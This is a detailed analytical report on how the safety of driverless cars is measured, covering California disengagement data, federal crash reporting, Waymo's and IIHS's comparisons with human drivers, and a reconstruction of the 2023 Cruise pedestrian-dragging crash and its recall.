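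Even an accurate label may not identify the fault. If a car chooses a bad route, the planning software may be wrong, or a sensor may have sent it bad data. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out that an engineer could tell which from the car's logs, but an outsider with only the DMV's files could not.

The takeovers that preceded crashes had quite different causes. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched crash reports from 2015 to 2019 with the disengagement files and found 41 disengagements followed by a crash. Problems with perception, hardware or software caused none of these disengagements. Software errors could still have been dangerous, because when a safety driver corrects one in time, there is no crash to match, whereas a driver who takes over because someone else is driving recklessly may still get hit. Some of the 41 were also missing from the companies'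 annual reports, so the files were incomplete even for takeovers followed by a crash.

### Why the rate misleads

Test drivers initiated 77 percent of the disengagements that Kohanpour and colleagues studied, so the disengagement rate depends on how cautious the drivers are as well as how good the software is. *Safety Case Templates* notes that the rate may fall simply because drivers come to trust the car. A company could also lower its rate by telling drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make testing more dangerous.

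The disengagement rate also depends on which roads the cars drive. Waymo argued in 2019 that its falling rate showed its cars were getting better at handling unusual situations. In the same post, it said that disengagements in new territory are "actually a good thing" because they reveal problems to fix. Both claims are reasonable, but a company that makes both can present either a fall or a rise as good news.

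Waymo's disengagements rose from 21 to 292 in 2021 while its miles rose less than fourfold, and Hawkins attributes the jump to a new vehicle. Its miles per disengagement fell by nearly three-quarters, but few people would conclude that its competence fell as much. Nuro's drop from 2,044 miles per disengagement to 646 may have a similar explanation, or its software may have become worse, and we can't tell which from the totals.

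Chance is a smaller problem, since the gap between the two companies is very unlikely to be luck. Zoox's 20 disengagements are compatible with a true average of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement, and even the low end is well above Waymo's 19,234. This difference still doesn't show that Zoox has the safer car, because the companies may have tested on different streets and counted different things. The California DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

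The files also leave out most of the driving, because they cover only California's public roads and companies can test elsewhere. In 2017, Waymo's California miles fell by almost half while its total doubled to nearly 2 million, because it had moved much of its testing to Phoenix. California supplied about 18 percent of its miles that year. Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is not in the files either.

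The largest omission is driverless service, because companies did not have to report disengagements for cars running under a deployment permit, the permit for public service. AB 3061, a California bill from the 2023–24 session, would have extended the reports to deployment, but the DMV's February 2026 description of the rules shows that the extension never took effect. By then, Waymo's driverless cars were covering more miles in a week, across all their cities, than Waymo had reported for its California test cars in the previous year.

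Simply extending disengagement reports to driverless cars would not have worked very well. With no driver in the car, nobody can take over at the moment of danger, so most of the disengagements counted would be cases where the car had already stopped.

### A disengagement rate set against a crash rate

In the 2022 version of their paper on the curse of rarity, Liu and Feng used disengagement reports to measure safety. They put the disengagement rate of the best automated cars at 2.0 per 100,000 miles and the crash rate of average American drivers at 1.9 per million miles. The first rate is about ten times the second, and they concluded that automated cars were still more than an order of magnitude less safe than human drivers.

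A takeover is not a crash, so the comparison needs a conversion between them. Let *d* be the disengagement rate, *c* the share of disengagements that would have become crashes if nobody had intervened, and *m* the rate of crashes that no takeover precedes. Then:

crash rate without a safety driver = *d* × *c* + *m*

Liu and Feng's tenfold gap follows if *m* is zero and *c* is 100 percent, meaning that every takeover prevented a crash. If *m* is still zero but *c* is 9.5 percent, the car crashes as often as a human driver. If *c* is 1 percent, it crashes about a tenth as often. The disengagement files contain no estimate of *c*, so we can't tell from them whether the car is much worse or much better than a human driver.

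Crashes that occurred during testing would give too favourable an estimate of *c*, because a safety driver was in the car to prevent others. Ward cites an earlier study that found one accident for every 178 disengagements. Using that ratio as *c* would give about 0.11 crashes per million miles, far below the human rate. A better method is to simulate what the software would have done after each takeover, as Waymo does, although the result then depends on the simulator.

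The size of the gap also depends on which company's disengagement rate is used for *d*. Liu and Feng don't name the company they chose. Waymo's 2021 rate was 12.6 disengagements per 100,000 miles, six times the rate they used, and would have given a 66-fold gap. With 2025 rates, the same method gives a gap of about 9-fold for Zoox and more than 800-fold for Nuro. A measure that can vary this much with a company's reporting habits is a poor guide to safety.

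The paper draws a conclusion about relative safety that the figures can't support, although Liu and Feng say that disengagements represent safety only "to a certain extent". Their argument about learning from rare events doesn't depend on the comparison.

### What the reports were good for

The reports were still of some use, and most of the country had no equivalent. Claims Journal (2020) called them the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. If a single company keeps the same cars, roads and instructions to drivers over a short period, a large change in its disengagement rate is probably meaningful.

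The mileage figures may have been more useful than the disengagement counts, because they depended less on judgement. They showed which companies were testing seriously. According to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), 20 permit holders did no testing on public roads in the year to November 2024. Tesla still reported no autonomous miles in 2018, when it was heavily promoting its self-driving ambitions.

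The descriptions sometimes also recorded real hazards. EasyMile, which makes driverless shuttles, reported in 2020 that its software had detected a collision hazard ahead and made an emergency stop. In its 2016 report, Waymo gave "recklessly behaving road user" as the cause of some takeovers, according to another Verge article mirrored on techyes. A test programme needs to include events like these, and companies had to disclose them before anyone was hurt.

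Engineers could rarely build a test from the reports. An engineer can't tell from the Waymo label whether the other person ran a red light or drove the wrong way down the street. Ward describes a study that tried to turn the reports through 2022 into simulated scenarios and found that many lacked the information needed to reconstruct the situation. An extra paragraph and a diagram in each record would have made the collection far more useful for studying rare scenarios.

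### What California requires now

California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's draft of a year earlier had kept disengagement reports, but the industry objected that drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons. The DMV accepted this argument in its *Final Statement of Reasons* and concluded that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

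The DMV describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary ones, but the rule's text covered only those involving a failure or a safety need. The DMV's description probably reflects what companies had come to report, though the DMV could also have corrected their reporting by enforcing its definition.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out the new requirements for testing, and a companion text from the California DMV covers public service:

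| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Driverless public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | Dropped | Dropped | Never required |
| System failures that led to a takeover | Monthly | Not required | Not required |
| Immobilised cars | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
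| Crashes | Copy of the federal report | Copy of the federal report | Copy of the federal report |
| Police notices of traffic violations | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

Crash and mileage reporting therefore continues in a new form, and California will keep the federal crash requirements even if the federal government repeals them. Most of the new testing reports became mandatory 120 days after the rules took effect, or in late August 2026 if that period began on the day of approval.

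A system-failure report must give the time of the takeover, its location to within about ten metres, and its underlying cause in language that a non-technical person can understand. Companies must report every such failure, whatever their simulations predict would have happened next, so they cannot use those predictions to leave out takeovers they consider harmless.

Which takeovers companies report now depends largely on the definition of a system failure. The rule defines it as a "malfunction" that prevents the system from driving reliably, and includes cases where its performance is "degraded or inhibited". For example, a safety driver might take over because the software has misread the cones and the test car is about to enter a closed freeway lane. Many long-tail failures are functional insufficiencies like this one, in which nothing is broken, so a company could argue that there was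 no malfunction to report. The permitted causes include construction and the actions of other road users, which suggests that the DMV wants these cases reported. But if companies read "malfunction" strictly, they could leave the most informative takeovers out of the new reports along with the trivial ones.

Hard-braking reports leave less room for interpretation. On roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more, a company must report any braking that is harder than 5 metres per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity), lasts at least half a second and cuts the speed by at least 3 metres per second. The company must also state what the software identified as the reason for braking. One option is "no recognized object", so the reports could show how often cars brake for nothing.

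The rules also require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, and another 50,000 without one, before a company can apply to deploy ordinary cars. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that the crash rate is probably below 60 per million miles, about 30 times the human rate that Liu and Feng used. The mileage requirement can screen out very poor systems, but other evidence is needed to justify releasing the rest.

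The reports on immobilised cars are probably the most useful addition for measuring the deployment gap. Companies must report the same details in driverless testing and in public service, including how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. With these and the mileage reports, the DMV can compare the rate of immobilisations before and after release, using the same definition. Outsiders may be able to do so too, depending on how much the companies withhold as confidential business information.

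The count may still miss some serious stoppages, because the DMV considers a car immobilised only if a person has to drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks traffic while waiting for an answer from remote staff, as some Waymos did during the San Francisco power cut, may not be counted if it then drives away by itself.

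## What crash records show against human drivers

Once a car operates without a human driver, crash records become the main public evidence about its safety. Comparing them with records of human crashes takes careful adjustment, because robotaxi companies must report minor collisions that most motorists would never report to the police.

### The federal reporting order

NHTSA collects these crashes under a Standing General Order that it first issued in 2021. The order binds the companies it names, which make automated or driver-assistance systems or operate driverless cars. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, sets these requirements:

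| | Automated driving systems | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | The same, except tow-aways |
| Report monthly | Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000, and cheaper ones if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Nothing |

A crash is reportable only if the system was on within 30 seconds of it. The car doesn't have to have hit anything, as long as it contributed to the crash or someone alleges that it did. Late or untruthful reporting can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

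Earlier versions of the order covered many more minor events. One report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Two companies often had to report the same crash, and companies had to send updates even when they had no new information. The 2025 amendment eliminated many of these reports, so a count from 2026 is not directly comparable with one from 2024.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the three fields that someone studying the deployment gap would most want to see: the version of the automated system, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the narrative of what happened. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, found that nearly every narrative was at least partly blacked out, and some were blacked out completely.

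Companies also don't have to report how many cars they run or how far they drive, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 incidents with automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly involving property damage. Waymo passed 100 million autonomous miles in July 2025 and 200 million seven months later, so the number of crashes would have risen even if the cars were improving.

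### Building a human benchmark

Waymo publishes its rider-only miles, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate for its cars. To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo uses police-reported crashes and estimated mileage from the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates tend to be higher in dense areas.

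The two rates must also use the same unit. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A collision between a Waymo and another car adds only one crashed vehicle to Waymo's record, so Waymo's rate should be compared with the 3.3. Liu and Feng compared disengagements with a human rate of 1.9 per million miles, which appears to count crashes when it should count vehicles.

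NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported injury rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. Waymo doesn't adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments because nobody has a good estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported. This probably makes those two comparisons slightly unfair to Waymo.

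Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, since police data don't count untouched vehicles either. This keeps the comparison consistent, but if a Waymo stops strangely and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash doesn't count toward Waymo's crash rate.

### Waymo's results

These are the results for 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
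|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 13 | 286 | 95% | 92–98% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash counts are derived from the percentages and rates that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from applying the Poisson model to those counts and treating the human rate as exactly known, so they account for chance variation in the counts but not for errors in the human benchmark.

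The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of only 48 percent, and these now make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The reduction is probably smaller because the software can avoid hitting the car ahead but has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

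An earlier, peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles found much the same pattern. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) divided the crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo was significantly worse than human drivers. Some types had few crashes, though, so the analysis could have missed a real disadvantage.

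Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers at 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles. But each figure covers every mile since the service began, so a bad software version would take a while to change it noticeably.

### Checks from outside the company

Waymo's employees wrote most of the research behind these figures, and the company has an obvious interest in the results. Waymo responds that journals have reviewed the methods and that anyone can download the data. The IIHS study addresses this concern better because it builds the comparison differently.

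Waymo raises the human crash count to allow for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues instead left the human count unchanged and narrowed the list of automated crashes. They read the narratives of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, leaving aside the expensive sensors and the company name on the vehicle. After exclusions, 736 incidents remained, and they answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of them.

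Driverless Waymos, which had driven about 50 million miles, were involved in 64 of these 159 crashes. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent). Their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower (interval, 68 to 89 percent). The two methods have quite different weaknesses but give very similar results for injuries.

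The IIHS study still depends on Waymo for the mileage and narratives. Two of its three authors had also co-written guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers, though that seems a minor concern.

The narratives matter more. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to analyse crash narratives from all operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model reached that conclusion in only seven, even though its instructions were to go by the points of contact. Jang attributes this to the way operators frame their accounts. Some narratives also omitted important facts. The model classified 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment as ones where nobody would have called the police, and none of those 20 narratives mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this problem by checking the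 airbag field separately, but a one-sided account could still have influenced their other judgements.

Insurance claims can be used to compare Waymo with human drivers without relying on police reports or crash narratives. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so Waymo's advantage isn't just due to newer cars.

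### How much depends on the benchmark

The agreement between Waymo and IIHS hides a large difference in one city. If we remove Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, its human injury rates can be compared directly with those of Teoh and colleagues, though the years differ somewhat:

| Human injury crash rate per million miles | Waymo's benchmark, uncorrected | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
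| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

Waymo's and IIHS's benchmarks for human crash rates are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high, probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive most.

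This choice matters because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the human injury crashes in Waymo's overall comparison. Using the IIHS rate for San Francisco instead of Waymo's, while keeping the correction for unreported crashes, would lower the overall reduction from 82 percent to about 71 percent. Waymo's benchmark is probably the better match for its routes, but the 82 percent figure is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

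Neither comparison covers freeways, where 22 percent of the human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS data happened. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate analysis. Its cars also seem to drive on slower streets. Almost half of the 64 Waymo crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes.

Another objection is that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That average is the right benchmark for estimating how the number of crashes would change if Waymo replaced ordinary driving, but a person deciding whether to take a Waymo or drive home sober would need a different one. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues add that beating the human average does not by itself make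 a service "safe".

### Empty cars and deaths

Driverless cars often have nobody inside who could be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. Of the driverless crashes analysed, 28 percent caused an injury, compared with 66 percent of crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car was occupied, the figure was 44 percent.

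Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone in the crash, including people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. This is a good reply, because if empty seats explained most of the reduction in injuries, the reduction in airbag crashes should be much smaller, but both are 82 percent.

It is still unclear whether Waymo's death rate differs from that of human drivers. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it has driven too few miles to show a significant difference. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles, or about six over Waymo's 271.3 million. Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so at most three were fatal. If two were fatal, the 95 percent confidence interval for the number expected at Waymo's true rate would be 0.2 to 7.2, which includes six. The human figure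 is probably also too high for the slower streets where Waymo mostly drives, which makes the comparison even less certain.

### Other operators

Waymo's competitors don't publish their driverless miles, so it is "impossible to know how common it is for their vehicles to crash", according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Teoh and colleagues found 32 driverless Cruise crashes in San Francisco that a human driver might have reported. With that many crashes, Cruise would have needed more than 13 million driverless miles there to match their human crash rate for the area. It had passed one million by early 2023 and stopped driverless service that October, so it probably fell well short. This suggests that Cruise crashed more often per mile than the area's human drivers, but comparing it with human drivers on San Francisco's busiest streets could reverse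 that conclusion.

Zoox had ten such crashes across supervised and driverless operation, which is too few to say much even if its mileage were known.

Tesla's taxi service started after the period that IIHS studied, and only its unsupervised miles would count in a comparison with human drivers. Crashes in its customers' cars can't be used, because a human is driving and the reporting rules are narrower. Even a million unsupervised miles with just one crash serious enough to report to the police wouldn't prove that the taxis crash less often than human drivers, because a fleet that crashed as often as the drivers in the IIHS study would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time.

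Jang compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate, which doesn't require the missing mileage data. Across all operators from 2021 to 2024, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In serious rear-end crashes, automated cars struck the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck from behind, while human drivers strike and are struck equally often.

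These results show something about how the cars behave, but not how often they crash. A fleet could have a favorable mix of crashes and still crash five times too often.

Filtering the federal files by driver can also mislead. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so selecting "none" for those years returns 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Tow-aways are an unreliable measure of severity too. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Jang attributes this to companies sending a truck for any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

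### A child struck near a school

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries.

Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting the child. According to Waymo, the always attentive model driver from its collision-avoidance tests would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. An impact at 14 miles per hour carries more than five times the energy of one at 6.

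The comparison is useful evidence about how quickly the car reacted. But the model driver appears to start from the same 17 miles per hour, so it doesn't show whether that speed was sensible. Many parents would slow down beside double-parked cars outside a school because a child might run out.

Waymo's car might have stopped before reaching the child if it had approached slightly more slowly. Under steady braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. The car slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour, so the square of its speed fell by 253 (17² − 6²). Braking equally hard over the same distance would have stopped a car approaching at the square root of 253, or just under 16 miles per hour. This is a rough calculation, because a slower car would also have arrived at a slightly different moment.

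NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The NTSB also opened an investigation. Both agencies could accept Waymo's account of the braking and still conclude that the car should have been going more slowly.

The collision is presumably one of Waymo's seven injury crashes with pedestrians through June 2026, compared with about 93 that human drivers would have had. After the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, argued that people should judge the technology on millions of miles of data and not on "a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. He is right about the crash rate, which one collision barely changes, but an investigator studying how the cars behave around schools can learn more from this collision than from the average.

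### How a low average can hide strange failures

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still make mistakes that no attentive person would make. Its injury crash rate has two parts:

crash rate = (human rate × share of human-type crashes that remain) + (new kinds of crash)

Waymo's injury crash rate is 0.67 per million miles, 82 percent below the human benchmark of 3.77, but it could include a new kind of crash that human drivers don't have. For example, if Waymo's cars prevented 84 percent of the crashes that people have, 0.60 per million miles would remain, and the other 0.07 could be the new kind. Over 271.3 million miles, that would be about 19 injury crashes. This split is invented, but the overall rate would be the same if the new kind were absent and the cars prevented slightly fewer ordinary crashes.

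Driverless cars may also harm different people from the ones they protect. The crashes they prevent elsewhere are little comfort to someone hit in circumstances that any human driver would have handled, but they give a city a very strong reason to allow the service.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. For example, Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses and driven into closed freeway work zones. If a child were in the way in one of every 1,000 illegal passes, there would still be a 90 percent chance that the crash record showed no sign of the problem after 100 passes.

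Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and the human crash benchmark omits those near misses too. Unlike one driver's bad habit, a flaw in Waymo's software can affect every car in the fleet that encounters the same situation.

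## The Cruise crash of October 2023, step by step

Before 2 October 2023, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. At 9:29 p.m. that day, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk at 5th and Market Streets in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car with no passengers. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

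Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to look for the technical cause. Cruise filed both reports with the CPUC in January 2024, with large parts of Exponent's blacked out (Cruise, 2024). Koopman (2024) combined them into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light, so the findings that embarrass the company are probably reliable.

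The table counts seconds from the moment the Cruise hit her:

| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
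| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The Cruise stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

### Prediction

The car's lidar detected the woman 38 seconds before the impact, and the software correctly predicted that she would be out of the car's lane before it arrived. The car therefore kept accelerating during the 2.6 seconds she took to cross in front of it. Koopman argues that this was inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. A court might have disagreed, because the law also allows "any other action" necessary to keep the pedestrian safe.

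She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. By then, the paths the software predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software checked whether either path would conflict with the Cruise's own route, but not whether the two paths would conflict with each other.

The car could have avoided her without foreseeing that collision. It was traveling at 15 mph when she stopped in the next lane. A rough calculation from the published speeds suggests that if it had stayed at 15 mph, it would have been about 33 feet from her when she landed and could have stopped in about 27 feet. The calculation allows for the half second the software took to order braking and assumes that the Nissan would have moved in the same way.

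The main gap at this stage was in specifying how the car should behave. Engineers could have tested a pedestrian crossing against the light, but the Cruise car would have passed a test that counted only collisions, because the pedestrian was out of its lane in time. A simulator can also make two other road users collide beside the test car, but that scenario reveals a fault only if someone has specified that the car should slow down when people near it are about to crash.

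### Tracking and braking

The software lost track of the woman about a second after the Nissan hit her. After that, it recognised her as a pedestrian only intermittently, the last time 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. It still detected an object ahead, and Cruise had programmed it to treat an unidentified object as a possible person. The car therefore braked, but so late that it slowed by only half a mile per hour before the impact.

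Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her if the software had commanded braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have needed to react instantly. A collision was probably unavoidable for any real system, although a quicker response would have made it less severe.

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car's collision with the pedestrian "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. The unredacted figures in its report don't support this. The Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision, which is plenty of time for a computer to react.

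Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian, since people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. That judgment is fair for most of that range, but a driver who saw the Nissan hit her and responded in two seconds would have started braking 0.9 seconds before the Cruise car struck her, just early enough to stop in time with the same brakes.

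Luu, a blogger who published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, discussed the crash with a former self-driving executive. The executive guessed that most people who noticed the Nissan's collision would have stopped completely, while Luu guessed that most would have slowed down. The executive also thought that few if any automated cars could interpret a scene well enough to do either. This is one anonymous opinion, but it suggests that the weakness was not unique to Cruise.

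A person tumbling over a car is much harder to test for than a pedestrian crossing the road. Real recordings are scarce, and a simulator might not reproduce what lidar and cameras detect when a body turns in the air. Staff could have thrown a dummy from a moving vehicle on a closed course and used the recordings in simulation, but that would have been worth doing only if someone had already identified the hazard.

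### Collision detection

After any collision, Cruise's software chose whether to stay put or pull over based on what the car had hit, which side of the car had made contact and how severe the collision seemed. The software was wrong about the woman's position, and this affected its decision. It also failed to recognise her, but that made no difference here because it treated everything except vehicles as a possible person.

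The software worked out where the contact had happened from the woman's tracked position just before the impact. By then she was so close and so low that the lidar sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, although she was in front of the car. It rated a side impact as less serious, so it chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. Exponent identified this misclassification as the root cause of the dragging.

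The error could have happened without a second vehicle. In its recall filing, Cruise described a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path, which could also be someone who had tripped or collapsed. This was probably the easiest failure in the sequence to find before release, because a team could have tested for it by laying a dummy in front of a car on a private track and varying the position of its limbs.

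### The map and the fallback

Even after the software selected a pullover, the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. But Cruise's map labelled the edge of that lane incorrectly, so the software did not classify the position as a valid stopping place. Localisation, the car's estimate of its own position, was not the source of the error. Simulations that used the same map could have repeated the mistake, but comparing the map with the street could have caught it.

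The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. It had already alerted remote assistance, and staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds, while the car was dragging the woman. One of them later recalled seeing her on the hood and hearing the bumps. If the car had waited for them to look at the scene, they could have told it to stay where it was.

Koopman suggests that criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking traffic may have motivated the immediate pullover. The visible parts of Exponent's report explain it only as a way to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision such as a scraped door, but the software could not reliably distinguish that from a collision that left a person under the car.

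The woman's legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side throughout the dragging. The software detected them briefly but never identified or tracked them. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, thinks the software's training data probably contained no recorded or simulated examples of trapped pedestrians.

The car stopped after 20 feet because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. According to the timeline in Luu's notes, its systems attributed this to a failed wheel-speed sensor, but the wheel was spinning on the woman's leg. Otherwise, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet looking for a place to stop, so this fallback happened to limit her injuries.

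A simulated test that ends at the first collision would not reach this stage. To test the fallback, engineers have to let the simulation continue and represent a person under the car, including the effect on the wheels. They also have to decide what the car should do when it has hit someone and can no longer locate that person. In this case, staying still until a human had looked would have been adequate.

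### Whether the crash was foreseeable

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Most of the sequence was therefore a case of functional insufficiency. The wrong label on the map is an exception, because it was an ordinary error.

Cruise's leaders saw the crash as a freak event. On 3 October, engineers asked whether the company should take its cars off the road until it had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the fleet's overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". After a meeting with the DMV that day, a Cruise lawyer complained that the regulator seemed to expect a car to predict someone else's hit-and-run. Luu quotes her agreeing with a colleague that this was an "insane hypothetical".

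Koopman replies that it is "quite foreseeable" for a vehicle to hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane. A driverless car will keep encountering dangerous situations that other people cause, and it has to respond reasonably to nearly all of them. Rarity alone does not make a risk acceptable, since deaths per mile are rare too. The Nissan's driver caused the initial collision but had no part in the decision to pull over.

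Preventing this sequence of events did not require predicting it exactly, and Cruise was right that nobody could have been expected to do so. Koopman lists several simpler safeguards, such as slowing down near a pedestrian in danger, treating a person who has disappeared from tracking as probably still nearby, and waiting for remote staff before moving after an injury. Waiting would have blocked a lane for a short time. Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A safety driver would very likely have prevented the dragging, but this is a larger demand than the others because keeping one in every car would have meant giving up driverless service.

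The word "unforeseeable" is also hard to reconcile with Cruise's later estimate that a similar collision could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A company planning to expand to many cities should expect to drive that far.

Exponent's comparison with human drivers is much less favourable to Cruise after the impact than before it. Exponent found that an alert and attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. Not every human driver meets this standard, since the Nissan's driver fled, but the Cruise car failed at a task that requires neither fast reactions nor unusual skill.

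The morning after the crash, Vogt proposed simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought "might be quite powerful". The chief operating officer suspected it would have stopped and never hit the woman. That is quite plausible, because software is good at avoiding many common human mistakes. But the simulation could not show why a Cruise car had driven on with a person underneath it.

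### The recall

On 2 November, Cruise recalled all 950 driving systems whose driverless software included this collision detection subsystem (NHTSA recall 23E-086). The affected software dated back to October 2021, so the design had been in use for about two years.

The recall updated the collision detection software. According to Cruise, a car with the update would have remained stationary after hitting the woman. It would presumably still have hit her, since the filing describes no change to how the software predicted the Nissan's collision with her or tracked her afterwards. The formal defect therefore included the failure that led the car to drag her, but not these earlier weaknesses.

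Cruise had already installed the update on its supervised test cars when it filed the recall, one month after the crash. The problem was evidently easy to fix once the company's engineers knew about it. They had missed it during two years of driverless operation because the situation was rare and, as far as the published evidence shows, nobody had staged it in a test.

### What Cruise told regulators

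The car sent Cruise two short videos within three minutes of the crash, but neither included the dragging. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody was notified until 6:28. An engineer had already worked out from remote-assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and told colleagues at 3:45. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had this information before Cruise met regulators later that morning.

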